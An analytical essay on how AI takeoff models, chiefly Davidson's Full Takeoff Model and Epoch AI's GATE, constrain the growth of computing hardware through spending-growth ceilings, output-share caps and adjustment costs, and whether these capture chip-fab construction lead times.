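# How AI takeoff models limit the growth of computing hardware, and whether those limits capture construction lead times

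## From money to working chips: what the models have to represent

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a large effect on the economy to being able to do nearly all the mental work that people now do. A takeoff model simulates that period in small time steps, starting from present levels of spending, hardware and software, to estimate how long it lasts. Researchers in AI safety and policy care about the length because it determines how much warning societies get. Ten years would leave time to see something go wrong with weaker systems and act on it before stronger ones arrive, while one year would leave very little.

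The Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which Tom Davidson built in 2023, is one such simulation. His summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines takeoff length as the number of years between the point when AI could take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks within a year or so of adjustment and the point when it could take over all of them. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020. In a second model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time.

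Both models contain a feedback loop. In the FTM, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, capital, labor and computing power together produce goods, hardware research and software research, and the output of each time step determines the capital, computing power and automation available in the next. More computing power allows more automation, which raises output and speeds up research, and these lead to more computing power. The rule that limits hardware growth therefore applies each time the loop repeats, and its effect compounds.

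### Why compute counts twice

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform. Developers use an enormous amount of it once to train an AI system, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights), and then use more every time the system runs. *GATE* treats training as a fixed cost and running as a recurring one, because a developer can copy finished weights any number of times, but each working copy needs its own chips.

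Takeoff length depends on both the size of the largest training run and the total number of chips. If a system could do half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, it would replace almost no workers. The milestones in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* therefore also require enough compute to replace everyone who does the tasks in question. He finds that this second requirement rarely binds and moves his results by less than a year. But this depends on his best guess that training a fully capable system would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. A world with enough chips for such a run could run something like ten trillion copies. Davidson warns that if training takes less than about 10^28 operations, there may be too few chips to run the copies that would speed up research. The total number of chips then matters much more than the size of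 the largest training run.

Training compute and running compute are also partly interchangeable, because a system that works longer on a problem can match one with more training. In GATE's default setting, a hundredfold increase in running compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit. The largest training run also uses only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so a developer can expand it without new chips by using a larger fraction. Davidson puts the realistic maximum at about 10% of the total. In 2022 that left room for the largest run to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which he expected to shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030. A limit on chip production therefore restrains the number of running copies immediately, but fully restrains the largest training run only once that fraction stops rising.

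### The stock of chips and the flow of deliveries

The bookkeeping takes two lines:

compute stock next year = compute stock this year − depreciation + deliveries

deliveries = spending × hardware per dollar

The compute stock is the AI hardware in use at a given time, measured in operations per year. Depreciation is the part of the stock that fails or goes out of service during a year, and deliveries are the new hardware that enters service. Hardware per dollar is the number of operations per year that one dollar of equipment can perform. GATE's benchmark is Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that cost roughly $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. One dollar therefore buys about 10^18 operations per year, and a billion dollars buys about 10^27, not counting buildings, cooling, networking and staff.

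The rule is Q(t+1) = (1 − δ)Q(t) + I(t)H(t), where Q is the stock, δ is the share that depreciates each year, I is spending and H is hardware per dollar. GATE sets δ at 30% a year. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI derives this figure from the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The GATE paper also cites obsolescence, which fits this accounting less well because an outdated chip still does as many operations as before while it remains in use.

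The stock is a level and deliveries are a flow, so the two can grow at different rates for years. With 30% annual depreciation and deliveries of 50 units, a stock of 100 units grows to 120 the next year. If deliveries keep growing by 20% a year, so does the stock. If deliveries instead start growing by 50% a year, the stock grows by about 33% in the first year, 41% in the second and 45% in the third, and only slowly approaches 50%. The stock also lags when deliveries stop growing. If they stay at 50 units a year, the stock still grows by 20%, then 12%, then 7%, and levels off near 167 units.

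Davidson estimates how fast chip production could grow and uses that rate as a proxy for growth in the stock of chips. He notes that the two rates match only while production growth is constant. The FTM tracks both production and the stock, which he says makes takeoff slightly slower. This delay comes from the arithmetic of accumulation, so it would exist even if factories could be built instantly. A simulation can therefore show the compute stock trailing a surge in spending by several years without modeling any construction time.

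Deliveries can grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more, and at modest rates the two growth rates roughly add up. They make very different demands on the physical world. A better chip design can often go down an existing production line, whereas twice as many chips of the same design need twice the production capacity. Davidson makes the split explicit by reading spending as the number of chips and hardware per dollar as the performance of each chip. (Some better chips do need new or upgraded factories, and the FTM has a delay for this, but the delay attaches to the quality of chips and not to their quantity.)

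His reading leaves out prices. If spending doubles quickly and the price of a chip rises by a quarter, deliveries rise by only 60%, and the rest of the extra money goes to sellers through higher prices. So a dollar limit in a model corresponds to a fixed limit on factory output only if prices stay constant.

These two lines deliberately exclude software. Effective compute, the quantity that drives automation in both models, is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only future chips. In the example above, where the stock would have grown from 100 to 120, doubling hardware per dollar raises it to 170 instead. Doubling software efficiency raises effective compute to 240 with no additional equipment. Construction times can slow the growth of physical compute, but they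 don't directly affect software efficiency.

### The physical chain

"Deliveries" depend on a long industrial process that begins with lithography tools, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the tools used for the most advanced chips. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer who builds AI systems for chip factories writes that each of these machines costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons, and that buyers wait 12 to 18 months for one. ASML relies on specialist suppliers, who need time to grind optics and build components.

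The tools go into a fab, or chip factory. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes fabs that cost billions of dollars, take several years to build, and have air a thousand times more free of particles than a hospital operating room's. It also reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made about 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024. The pace of expansion therefore depends heavily on one firm's willingness to invest.

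The next stage is wafer processing. A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips, and it goes through thousands of steps. According to the Samsung engineer, processing one wafer can take months, and a new advanced fab has historically needed one to two years of trial runs before enough of its chips work. More analysis has limited benefit, because some defects appear only in high-volume production, and a change in one step can cause a fault hundreds of steps later.

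Processors need memory to supply them with data. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips with wires running vertically through it. Manufacturers make it with a different process and cannot put it on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so they mount the two side by side on a connecting layer, a step called advanced packaging.

The finished packages then need a data center. According to the Stanford review, one Nvidia rack of 72 processors gives off 120 kilowatts of heat. Cold air can't carry that much away, so the building needs liquid cooling, as well as a power supply large enough for the racks. Chips don't add to the compute stock while they are in a warehouse or in a hall waiting for a grid connection.

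Some of these steps can overlap. A chipmaker can order lithography tools while the concrete is curing, memory makers can expand alongside processor makers, and a cloud company can start on a data center and its power supply before the chips for it exist. Others have to wait. Nobody can install tools before the structure is complete or learn from wafers that have not yet been through the line, and packaging needs both the processor and the memory. The delay from start to finish is therefore the length of the slowest path through the chain:

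first wafers = later of (building finished, tools delivered) + installation + wafer processing

working compute = latest of (packaged chips, data center, power)

If the building takes thirty months and the tools take eighteen, getting the tools in twelve does not make production start any sooner. Economists and engineers use "lead time" to mean the whole span from a firm decision to invest until the new equipment starts producing.

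The delay between spending money and getting working chips depends on where there is spare capacity. When a fab already has idle lines, making more chips takes only a wafer run and packaging. Chipmakers can also switch lines from other products to AI chips, and Davidson suspects that this switching, more than new capacity, explained the AI chip market's growth of about 30% a year when he wrote. Switching is quick, but once no lines are left to switch, further growth has to wait the full lead time of a new fab.

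Money alone may not shorten lead times. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* finds that Nvidia's revenue in a single year almost equals 25 years of combined research and capital spending by the five largest makers of chip equipment. It argues that Nvidia could pay for entire new generations of fabs. This suggests that the buyers of AI hardware have the funds to relieve the bottleneck, but it does not show how fast the toolmakers could turn those funds into machines.

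The takeoff models assume that automation has a large effect on research and output, so it matters a good deal whether AI would also speed up the expansion of chip production. The Samsung engineer estimates that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, the output of advanced fabs would grow by 17% or 18% a year instead of 14%. Planning and defect analysis would get much faster, but concrete would still take about a month to cure and equipment would still need weeks or months of testing. He calls the estimate a guess from personal experience, and it covers only the first two or three years. Still, his distinction between work that thinking can shorten and work that takes a fixed time seems sound.

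### Four stand-ins for the chain

Most takeoff models contain none of these steps. Between them, they use four kinds of reduced form, meaning a rule that reproduces an overall pattern without representing the process behind it.

- A growth ceiling fixes a maximum rate at which spending on compute, or compute itself, can grow. With a ceiling of 25%, spending of $400 billion this year can be at most $500 billion next year, however profitable more would be. The FTM has a ceiling of this kind, at a rate that doubles spending about every three years after investors see AI's potential.
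- A share ceiling fixes the maximum fraction of world output that can go to compute. If output is $100 trillion and the ceiling is 10%, the figure in the FTM, spending stops at $10 trillion a year.
- An adjustment cost makes fast expansion expensive without forbidding it. In a common textbook version, adding 10% to the stock within a year costs 5% more than the list price, and adding 100% costs 50% more. GATE has a much steeper version for compute.
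- A capacity parameter is a number for physical output that a model uses as its limit. The modeler decides, say, that the world can make ten million AI chips a year, and no offer of money produces the next one.

None of these rules includes an opening date for any facility. The growth ceiling and the adjustment cost limit speed, the share ceiling limits size, and the capacity parameter takes whatever value the modeler chooses. A lead time is a delay, which raises the question of whether a limit on speed can represent one.

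The limits in both models were apparently meant to reflect construction lead times, at least roughly, because construction times were used as evidence for them. Davidson found estimates of two to five years for building a fab, assumed that the number of fabs could double in that time, and got growth of 14% to 35% a year. He thought the assumption was aggressive and weighed the result with other evidence, such as wartime munitions output. Epoch AI started from data on 635 fab projects, where going from construction to production took 1.6 to 2.2 years depending on the region, and set the timescale of GATE's adjustment cost at two years.

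In each case, the model represents a lead time as a limit on the growth rate. Under a growth limit, some of the new compute arrives immediately and a little more arrives each year, but no amount of money can make it arrive in bulk. If the only constraint is a three-year lead time, an investor gets no extra compute for three years and then receives the whole order, even if it is ten times the old stock.

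## Spending-growth and share-of-output ceilings in the Full Takeoff Model

In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson sets in advance how fast spending on compute grows, and a few caps limit how far it can rise. The model does not simulate investors' decisions. Until spending reaches a cap, it grows at the set rate whether or not the investment is profitable, and the prospect of larger profits does not make it grow faster.

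Davidson uses continuously compounded growth rates. A rate of 22% multiplies spending by e^0.22, or about 1.25, over a year, which is 25% annual growth. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate, so at 22% spending doubles in a little over three years.

### Wake-up

Davidson put the AI chip market at the time at about $20 billion a year and the revenue of the whole semiconductor industry at about $550 billion. He also believed that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. He concluded that governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies had not yet grasped what was at stake, and that investment would rise much faster once they did, a moment he calls wake-up. He thought it would come at the latest when AI was producing that much value, and probably earlier, after impressive demonstrations.

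In the model, wake-up happens when AI could profitably take over a certain fraction of cognitive tasks with less than a year of adjustment. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy puts that fraction at 6% in the main text and 3% in a footnote. He estimates that 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year in wages, so 6% is worth roughly $3 trillion and 3% roughly $1.5 trillion. The threshold depends on what AI could do, not on what companies have deployed, so wake-up can come well before companies earn revenue from automating those tasks.

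Both figures are far below the 20% of tasks automated at which Davidson starts timing the takeoff. By then spending has already been growing at the faster rate for a while, so the post-wake-up rules apply throughout the takeoff. Davidson thinks this ordering is very likely in reality too, because by his rough calculation automating 20% of tasks would add about $20 trillion to world output, and it would be surprising if nobody had noticed AI's potential by then.

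Wake-up raises several growth rates. Growth in spending on hardware research (designing better chips and ways to make them) goes from about 4% a year to 17%, and growth in spending on software research from about 20% to 25%. The growth rate of spending on chips changes less than the name "wake-up" suggests. Davidson's rough extrapolation had spending on discrete graphics processors, the chip category he uses for his central estimates, growing fivefold by 2030. Counted from 2022, that is about 20% a year, nearly the post-wake-up rate. For AI chips alone, the extrapolations he used implied fifteenfold growth, or about 34% a year, which is faster than the model allows after wake-up.

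He attributes this to production lines switching over from other chips, which cannot go on forever. But the comparison also points to a weakness he acknowledges, which is that the FTM does not separate AI compute from other compute. A ceiling on total chip spending can't represent a period when the total grows slowly while spending on AI chips grows very fast.

### Where the three-year doubling comes from

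Davidson assumes that after wake-up, the supply of chips rather than willingness to pay limits how much compute the world gets. His example is a buyer who wants $100 billion worth of AI chips in 2022. Nvidia's data-center revenue was then about $10 billion a year, so the buyer would have had to settle for chips much less suited to AI. More money would have sped up production only somewhat. So he asked how fast chip production could grow if the world were trying about as hard as it could.

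He had no direct evidence for this. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his study, he collects four growth rates that seemed loosely relevant and takes a range from each:

| Evidence | Growth a year | Range Davidson took from it | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 5–20% | left out of the average |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15–30% | 22.5% |
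| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% | 25% |
| Time to build a fab (2 to 5 years) | 14–35% | 10–25% | 17.5% |

The average of the three midpoints is 21.7%, which he rounds to 22%. That is the origin of the three-year doubling.

Davidson's summary lists semiconductor revenue among the evidence, but the industry-wide figures have no weight in the average. He found them the least informative because ordinary demand had limited the industry's growth, and it would not do so after wake-up. TSMC is a better guide, since a single company can grow by taking customers from its rivals. Its capital spending was growing 35% a year, which suggests that the extra revenue did not come only from higher prices. But its workforce grew only 8% a year, and Davidson doubted that output could grow 30% a year for long without faster hiring.

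American munitions output during the war shows how fast an industry can grow when demand is nearly unlimited. It rose by as much as 80% a year, though from a low base. But much of that growth came from refitting existing factories, and a car plant cannot be refitted to make advanced processors. Davidson also considered the growth of the AI chip market but set it aside because he thought it came mostly from production lines switched from other products.

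The time to build a fab is the only construction time in the table, and it has little influence on the result. Without it, the average would be about 23.8% and spending would double every 2.9 years instead of every 3.2. Fab construction time has no other effect in the model, so it changes the doubling time by only about three months.

Davidson describes his estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and says he would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%. At 40%, chip production would have to double in less than 21 months, which he found hard to believe for such a complicated process. He also suspects that treating revenue growth as growth in the number of chips overstates how many more chips were made. Chip prices have probably risen as chips improved, so part of the past revenue growth reflects quality. Correcting for that would lower the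 22% slightly and raise his forecast of hardware progress, and he thinks the second effect is probably larger.

### How a building time became a growth rate

The assumption that the number of fabs can double in the time it takes to build one amounts to a formula:

growth rate = ln 2 / T

where T is the time to build a fab. Davidson's reasoning is that the experts at each existing fab could help to set up one more while they train people to work there. He had doubts about this, which is why he took only 10–25% from it.

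More generally, the growth rate is ln(1 + n) / T, where T is the time it takes to build a fab and n is the number of new fabs that the industry starts for each one it already has. If a fab takes three years, then n = 1 gives a growth rate of 23%, n = 1/2 gives 14% and n = 3 gives 46%. Construction time doesn't determine n, which depends on how many lithography machines the toolmakers can ship, how many trained engineers there are, and how much chipmakers are willing to invest in anticipation of future demand. Davidson's value of n = 1 is a guess about the spread of expertise, so the estimate that seems most closely based on a measured lead time depends just as much on an unmeasured number.

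After Davidson's conversion, the model keeps the 22% growth rate but not the building time. It applies that rate from the moment of wake-up, so in the first year of fast growth the world gets about 25% more chips than the year before, even though a fab begun at wake-up would not open for two to five years. That growth is possible only with spare capacity or existing lines to convert, and the model has no variable for whether either exists.

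Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the model's parameter values and rerun the simulation. Davidson and Epoch AI also ran it 10,000 times, drawing each parameter at random between a cautious and an aggressive value. Changing the spending-growth rate makes growth faster or slower, but it doesn't add a delay between the decision to expand and the first new chips.

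### The largest training run

The largest training run can outgrow world spending for as long as its fraction of the world's chips is still rising. In the FTM,

spending on the largest run = world spending on compute × fraction of the world's compute in that run

and the two growth rates add up. After wake-up the fraction rises quickly until it reaches its cap.

It is a little unclear how quickly the fraction grows. In the summary, Davidson gives "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but a continuous rate of 72% only doubles the fraction each year, approximately, and tripling it needs 110%. The long report contains both versions. Davidson expects a tenfold increase every two years in one passage, which is about 110% a year, but uses 75% in his totals. At 75%, spending on the largest run initially grows at 97% a year, which multiplies it by 2.6 annually, compared with 3.7 if the fraction grows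 at 110%.

Both are slower than the growth from 2012 to 2018, when he estimates the fraction grew about 150% a year, or tenfold every eighteen months. He expects the engineering to get harder as developers spread a single run over more chips, though he could imagine anything from a tenfold increase every four years to a hundredfold increase in one year.

A developer could reach the 10% cap by using 30% of all chips for four months, which Davidson already considers somewhat aggressive. If the fraction starts at a tenth of the cap, it reaches the cap after about two years of tripling each year, or a little over three years of doubling. After that, the largest run grows only as fast as world spending, at 22% a year.

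Because of this two-speed path, a model with a modest growth ceiling can still produce a very fast takeoff. Davidson describes a single large buyer who makes a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and, without any new construction, uses it for a run a hundred times larger than any before. If that increase is enough to take AI from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating nearly all of them, the takeoff ends before any new fab could affect it. Oddly, he notes, the surest way to prevent this is to scale up training early, while AI is still weak, so that no room remains for such a jump later. He does not go as far as recommending this, because larger runs could bring wake-up forward by many years.

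If wake-up has not happened by 2030, the FTM holds the largest training run's share of the world's compute constant from then until wake-up, so the run grows at the same rate as total compute.

### Caps on the share of world output

Spending cannot grow 22% a year forever in an economy growing at 3%, so Davidson adds caps. Total spending on compute stops rising faster than output once it reaches 10% of world output. Since one training run can use at most 10% of chips, the largest run is capped at about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion a year, as he states in the summary. He caps hardware research separately, also at 1%.

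He derives the 10% from wages. About 60% of the world's income goes to human workers. If AI systems did the work of human brains, their users might pay a similar share of output to rent the chips that run them. He then cuts the 60% to 10%, partly because running AI involves costs other than chips and partly because physical bottlenecks might keep the income from AI below what people earn now. The final figure therefore depends mostly on the size of the cut, which is a matter of judgment. The long report still uses an earlier value of 30% in places, which shows that the argument doesn't determine the number precisely.

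The cap on research spending also differs between the long report and the summary. The long report sets it at 3% of output, about $2.5 trillion a year. Davidson estimates that the chip industry's revenue is about six times its research spending, and he applies that ratio to a future chip industry with revenue of $30 trillion. This gives about $5 trillion, which he halves because the whole world now spends only about $2 trillion on all research. The same steps with a $10 trillion chip industry give a little under 1% of output, close to the figure in the summary. If research spending starts at $70 billion and grows 17% a year, it takes about 21 years to reach the 3% cap and about 15 to reach the lower one.

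During the takeoff, the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) limits compute spending almost entirely through its growth rate rather than through the caps on its share of output. When Davidson wrote, the $20 billion AI chip market was about 0.02% of world output. In the FTM, the share of output spent on compute grows 19% a year (22% spending growth minus the economy's ordinary 3%), so that market would take about 32 years to reach 10% of output. Starting from the revenue of the entire semiconductor industry, it would take about 14 years. Davidson notes that in most of his simulations, AI can do every cognitive task before spending reaches the cap.

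Davidson built his model on Bio Anchors (2020), Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, which has a much tighter limit. As Davidson describes it, spending on the largest training run rises quickly to about $200 billion and then grows at 3% a year. The world economy also normally grows at 3%, so the rule in effect caps this spending at about a quarter of one percent of output. Seven years after a run costing $200 billion, the largest run costs about $250 billion under the Bio Anchors rule and about $930 billion at the FTM's 22% growth rate.

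Davidson defends his higher cap by arguing that training runs of this size will take place when AI already produces tens of trillions of dollars a year. If that is right, a limit of a quarter of a percent looks too cautious, because companies would be passing up an investment likely to return many times its cost. But the argument depends on AI companies collecting enough of that value to pay for the chips, which Davidson does not model.

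Davidson's cap on total compute, 10% of world output, is best read as a limit on finance. He bases it on what users would pay, since in the long run investors can't spend more on chips than the chips earn. If an AI boom doubled world output, the cap would automatically double from $10 trillion to $20 trillion, whereas a physical limit, such as the number of lithography machines or gigawatts of electricity available, wouldn't change just because output had grown. Because the cap is in dollars, it also allows fewer chips when their price rises. The cap on research has an even looser basis, an industry ratio adjusted by hand. Davidson does not consider what voters would tolerate or how much of the economy a government could direct to chips in a race with a rival. In a national emergency, governments spend without expecting a return, so a different limit would apply and nothing in the argument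 for 10% would keep spending at that level.

### When output speeds up, compute spending follows at once

Davidson estimated a growth rate for spending on chips, but inside the FTM he applies it to the share of output that goes to chips:

spending on compute = world output × share of output spent on compute

If output grows at 3% and compute spending at 22%, compute's share of output has to grow at 19%. The simulation holds the share's growth at 19% and lets output growth vary, so when AI raises the growth rate of the world economy, the growth rate of compute spending rises by the same number of percentage points. In Davidson's example, a rise in GDP growth from 3% to 7% adds four points to the growth of spending on the largest training run. The table extends this to 30% GDP growth, the rate at which he would call growth explosive, for a world that initially spends $100 billion on compute.

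| Growth of world output | Growth of compute spending | Doubling time | Spending after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 3.2 years | $193 billion |
| 7% | 26% | 2.7 years | $218 billion |
| 30% | 49% | 1.4 years | $435 billion |

The acceleration comes from the feedback loop, which also raises the ceiling that is supposed to restrain it. In a simplified version of the model without bottlenecks, AI adds half a percentage point to economic growth for every 1% of cognitive tasks it performs, if effective compute is growing at about 100% a year. When AI performs 45% of tasks, it adds about 22 points, as much as the growth in compute spending that Davidson assumed would come from human investment. At 60%, it adds 30 points, as shown in the bottom row of the table.

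The extra spending also turns into chips without delay. In Davidson's long report, the FTM's compute stock follows the standard accumulation rule but without depreciation, so the world's chip spending in one year becomes working hardware the next.

Suppose world growth jumped from 3% to 30% at the start of 2030. In the model, the continuously compounded growth rate of chip purchases would then rise from 22% to 49% a year (a 49% continuous rate is equivalent to a 63% annual increase). If the chip industry had no slack, the additional chips would have to come from fabs that companies started building two to five years earlier, based on Davidson's range of construction times, when nobody had a reason to build them.

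A real takeoff would probably accelerate gradually, so the jump exaggerates the problem in any single year. But a gradual start would only spread the shortfall over more time, without reducing its eventual size. If the extra 27 points of growth reached chip production three years late, annual production would end up lower by a factor of e^(0.27 × 3), or about 2.2, for as long as growth stayed that fast.

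Faster economic growth also pushes growth in compute spending above the range Davidson found believable. He said that growth in chip production above 40% would surprise him. In the model, compute spending grows faster than 40% a year once world output grows faster than 21% a year, and the simulations regularly exceed that as AI approaches full automation. One could fairly reply that his range describes a world in which people do the work, while a world with 30% growth has AI to plan factories and find defects. But that reply needs an argument that AI makes fabs quicker to build. The FTM's link between output growth and spending growth doesn't provide one, because it assumes that chip production speeds up as much as everything else.

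Davidson considers the link with GDP conservative, and his reason has some force. He expects AI workers to concentrate on building fabs and getting more chips out of each one, because demand for compute would be enormous. The model already concentrates them on software and chip design, but it gives chip production only the average boost of the whole economy. In the long run he may well be right that the average is too low, but for the first years it seems too high. The Samsung engineer's estimate of the gain from automated office work comes to three or four percentage points of extra growth in fab output, compared with the 27 points that the FTM adds when world growth reaches 30%. The estimate is rough, but unlike the link with GDP, it is specifically about fabs.

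The rule could therefore allow too much compute growth early in a takeoff, before the new fabs open, and too little later. These errors do not cancel out in an estimate of how long the takeoff lasts, because extra early compute compounds through the feedback loop.

### The one explicit delay

The FTM's only true waiting time is a lag between hardware research and the start of production of better chips. Davidson includes it because a new design has to be manufactured before anyone can use it, and sometimes that requires a new generation of manufacturing equipment. The default lag is one year, an average over improvements that need a new or upgraded fab and improvements that existing production lines can handle.

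If researchers find a way in 2030 to get 50% more computation from each dollar of chips, buyers in the model can get the better chips from 2031. The effect is still gradual, because the new chips are at first a small part of all installed chips. The model includes no further delay for producing them in large numbers or building data centers around them. Davidson accepts that one year could be too short if hardware improved very fast, because the companies that supply the fabs would then need new factories too. A longer delay would make software progress matter more relative to hardware progress.

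In the Full Takeoff Model, AI can increase the supply of compute through better chip designs or through more spending on chips. A design breakthrough that doubles performance takes effect after a one-year delay. An economic boom that doubles spending on chips of the existing design takes effect immediately, although it requires twice the production capacity. The model therefore delays the introduction of new designs, which is sometimes quick, but not the expansion of production capacity, which is almost always slow.

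Hardware progress also lags behind research spending, and this delay is easy to confuse with a lead time. Davidson fits a standard model of research to historical data and finds that each doubling of cumulative hardware research has led to about five doublings of hardware per dollar. After wake-up, annual research spending grows at 17%. He bases that rate on episodes such as American defense research, which grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and on recent growth of 17% to 19% at Nvidia and ASML. Hardware progress depends on cumulative research, which responds slowly to faster annual spending. By his calculation, the growth rate of cumulative research passes 10% only after about eight years, so the improvement in chips builds up over a decade or more. This delay would exist even if new designs went into production immediately.

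Davidson worries that his ceiling is too strict. It allows research budgets to grow faster, but it doesn't allow a one-time jump, in which budgets more than double in a year or two and then grow more slowly. Such a jump would considerably shorten the wait for better hardware, but he left it out because he was unsure whether the field could use that much money well so soon.

### Why Davidson imposed the paths, and what reviewers objected to

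Davidson knew that his model doesn't represent how investors choose how much to invest. His summary lists the failure to model what actors gain from large training runs and research as a limitation, and it calls the assumptions about investment before and after wake-up "hacky". He thought he could leave out incentives because the potential value of AI was hundreds of times larger than the money going into it. If nearly everyone wants more chips than the factories can make, modeling demand carefully adds little, and the speed at which factories can expand matters most.

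That argument seems reasonable for the years just after wake-up. It is weaker if AI companies cannot keep the value they create. Competition could push the price of AI services so low that customers got almost all the benefit, and then no one could raise the money for much larger runs, however useful the results. Davidson regards this as a real possibility and as a way for takeoff to be slower than the model predicts. In that case, the 22% he estimated as the most that supply could manage would be more than investors wanted to fund, but the simulation would still assume that spending.

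One reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, calls the work close to the best that this kind of analysis can achieve, but compares it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The model depends at many points on the particular form of an equation, and any of those forms could be badly wrong. One example, which the reviewer doesn't single out, is the rule that the share of output spent on compute grows at a constant rate. Davidson had limited evidence for that rate at today's pace of economic growth, and none that the share would keep growing at 19% when the economy was growing ten times faster.

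The reviewer also objects that Davidson leaves out the time it takes to put new AI to use. Davidson partly allows for this by counting a task as automated only when the changes would take less than a year. The reviewer replies that a delay of this kind may change the shape of a takeoff, not just its length. In a runaway process, each round of improvement is faster than the last, and that can't continue if every round includes some minimum wait. The reviewer has software deployment in mind, but the reasoning applies at least as well to factories, since a fab takes at least several years, while an office can change its workflows in weeks once it decides to.

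This objection is stronger than a complaint that 22% is too high or too low. Davidson can lower a growth rate, and his random sampling does so in many of the 10,000 runs, but this only slows the same smooth curve, in which more output still leads immediately to more chips.

The third complaint is that nobody had tested the model against events. The reviewer suggests starting it in 2012 and checking how well it reproduces the following decade, or identifying its earliest surprising predictions, for around 2027, and waiting to see whether they come true. The reviewer admits that the first test would be partly circular, since Davidson chose some of his parameter values with that decade in mind. The ceiling on chip spending allows a cleaner version of the second test, because companies report world spending on AI hardware every quarter.

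To address the missing incentives, Davidson proposed a different kind of model, in which investment depends on expected returns. Epoch AI was already working on one when he published. In *GATE*, spending on compute is chosen within the model, and the cost of expanding quickly limits it. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE, Greenblatt judges that it does better than Davidson's model at showing how money earned from AI automation goes into building more fabs.

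## GATE's rising cost of fast expansion

In GATE, a planner decides each year how much output goes to consumption, ordinary capital, compute hardware, hardware research and software research, with no wake-up or preset growth rate for spending. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task. The planner may spend half of world output on chips in the first year, but the faster it buys compute, the higher the price. This extra expense is GATE's adjustment cost.

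### The two equations

The first equation gives the bill, and the second is the earlier rule for the compute stock, with spending counted at list price:

I_Q = (Q / (χaH)) × [(a × I_q × H / Q + 1)^χ − 1]

yearly change in Q = I_q × H − δQ

In Epoch AI's documentation, I_q is what the new hardware would cost at list price, without adjustment costs, and I_Q is what the planner actually pays. Q, H and δ again stand for the compute stock, hardware per dollar and depreciation. The parameter a is a number of years that Epoch AI calls the adjustment timescale, and the exponent χ controls how steeply the cost rises. Only I_q enters the second equation, so whatever the planner pays above list price adds nothing to the stock.

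The first equation becomes easier to read with one substitution. Let g be the year's deliveries as a fraction of the stock, before subtracting depreciation:

g = I_q × H / Q

The term Q/H in front of the bracket then equals I_q/g. Dividing both sides by I_q gives the average cost multiple, which is how many times the list price the planner pays:

average multiple = ((ag + 1)^χ − 1) / (χag)

The last chip of the year costs more than the average one. Differentiating I_Q with respect to I_q gives its price:

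marginal multiple = (ag + 1)^(χ − 1)

When g is close to zero, both multiples are close to 1, so a planner who expands very slowly pays about the list price. GATE's defaults are a = 2 years and χ = 4. The table applies these defaults to a stock that would cost $100 billion at list price.

| Deliveries as a share of the stock (g) | Average multiple | Multiple for the last chip | Cost at list price | What the planner pays |
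|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 | $30 billion | $69 billion |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 | $50 billion | $188 billion |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 200% | 39 | 125 | $200 billion | $7.8 trillion |

GATE uses the textbook form for ordinary capital (buildings, vehicles, machines), with a = 1 and χ = 2, so adding 100% to that stock in a year costs 1.5 times the list price instead of ten times.

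The 30% row is a little odd. Since 30% of the hardware fails each year, deliveries of 30% only replace what broke. The chip industry then makes the same number of chips each year and has nothing to adjust to, yet the planner pays 2.3 times the list price. This happens because the formula bases the markup on all deliveries, not just on growth.

### A soft ceiling

Turning the formula around shows how much compute a given budget buys. Let s be the year's spending divided by the list-price value of the existing stock. Then

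g = ((χas + 1)^(1/χ) − 1) / a

With an exponent of 4, deliveries grow roughly with the fourth root of spending once spending is large. A planner who adds 100% to the stock each year would add 216% by spending ten times as much, and 423% by spending ten times as much again. These increases multiply deliveries by 2.2 and then 2.0, and the multiplier approaches 1.8, the fourth root of ten, as spending keeps rising. Enough spending can achieve any growth rate, so this is not a strict ceiling, but faster growth soon becomes very expensive.

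Where the soft ceiling sits depends on how valuable the stock already is. Suppose the planner spends 10% of world output on hardware, about $11 trillion a year, at different stages of the buildout:

| Value of the existing stock at list price | Deliveries as a share of the stock | Growth after depreciation | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 434% | 404% | 253 |
| $100 billion | 222% | 192% | 49 |
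| $1 trillion | 104% | 74% | 11 |
| $10 trillion | 38% | 8% | 2.9 |

GATE therefore constrains expansion least at the start, when the whole stock is cheap compared with world output, and more as the stock becomes more valuable. Better chips loosen the constraint by making the existing stock cheaper to replace. The Full Takeoff Model's 22% ceiling, by contrast, does not depend on the size of the stock.

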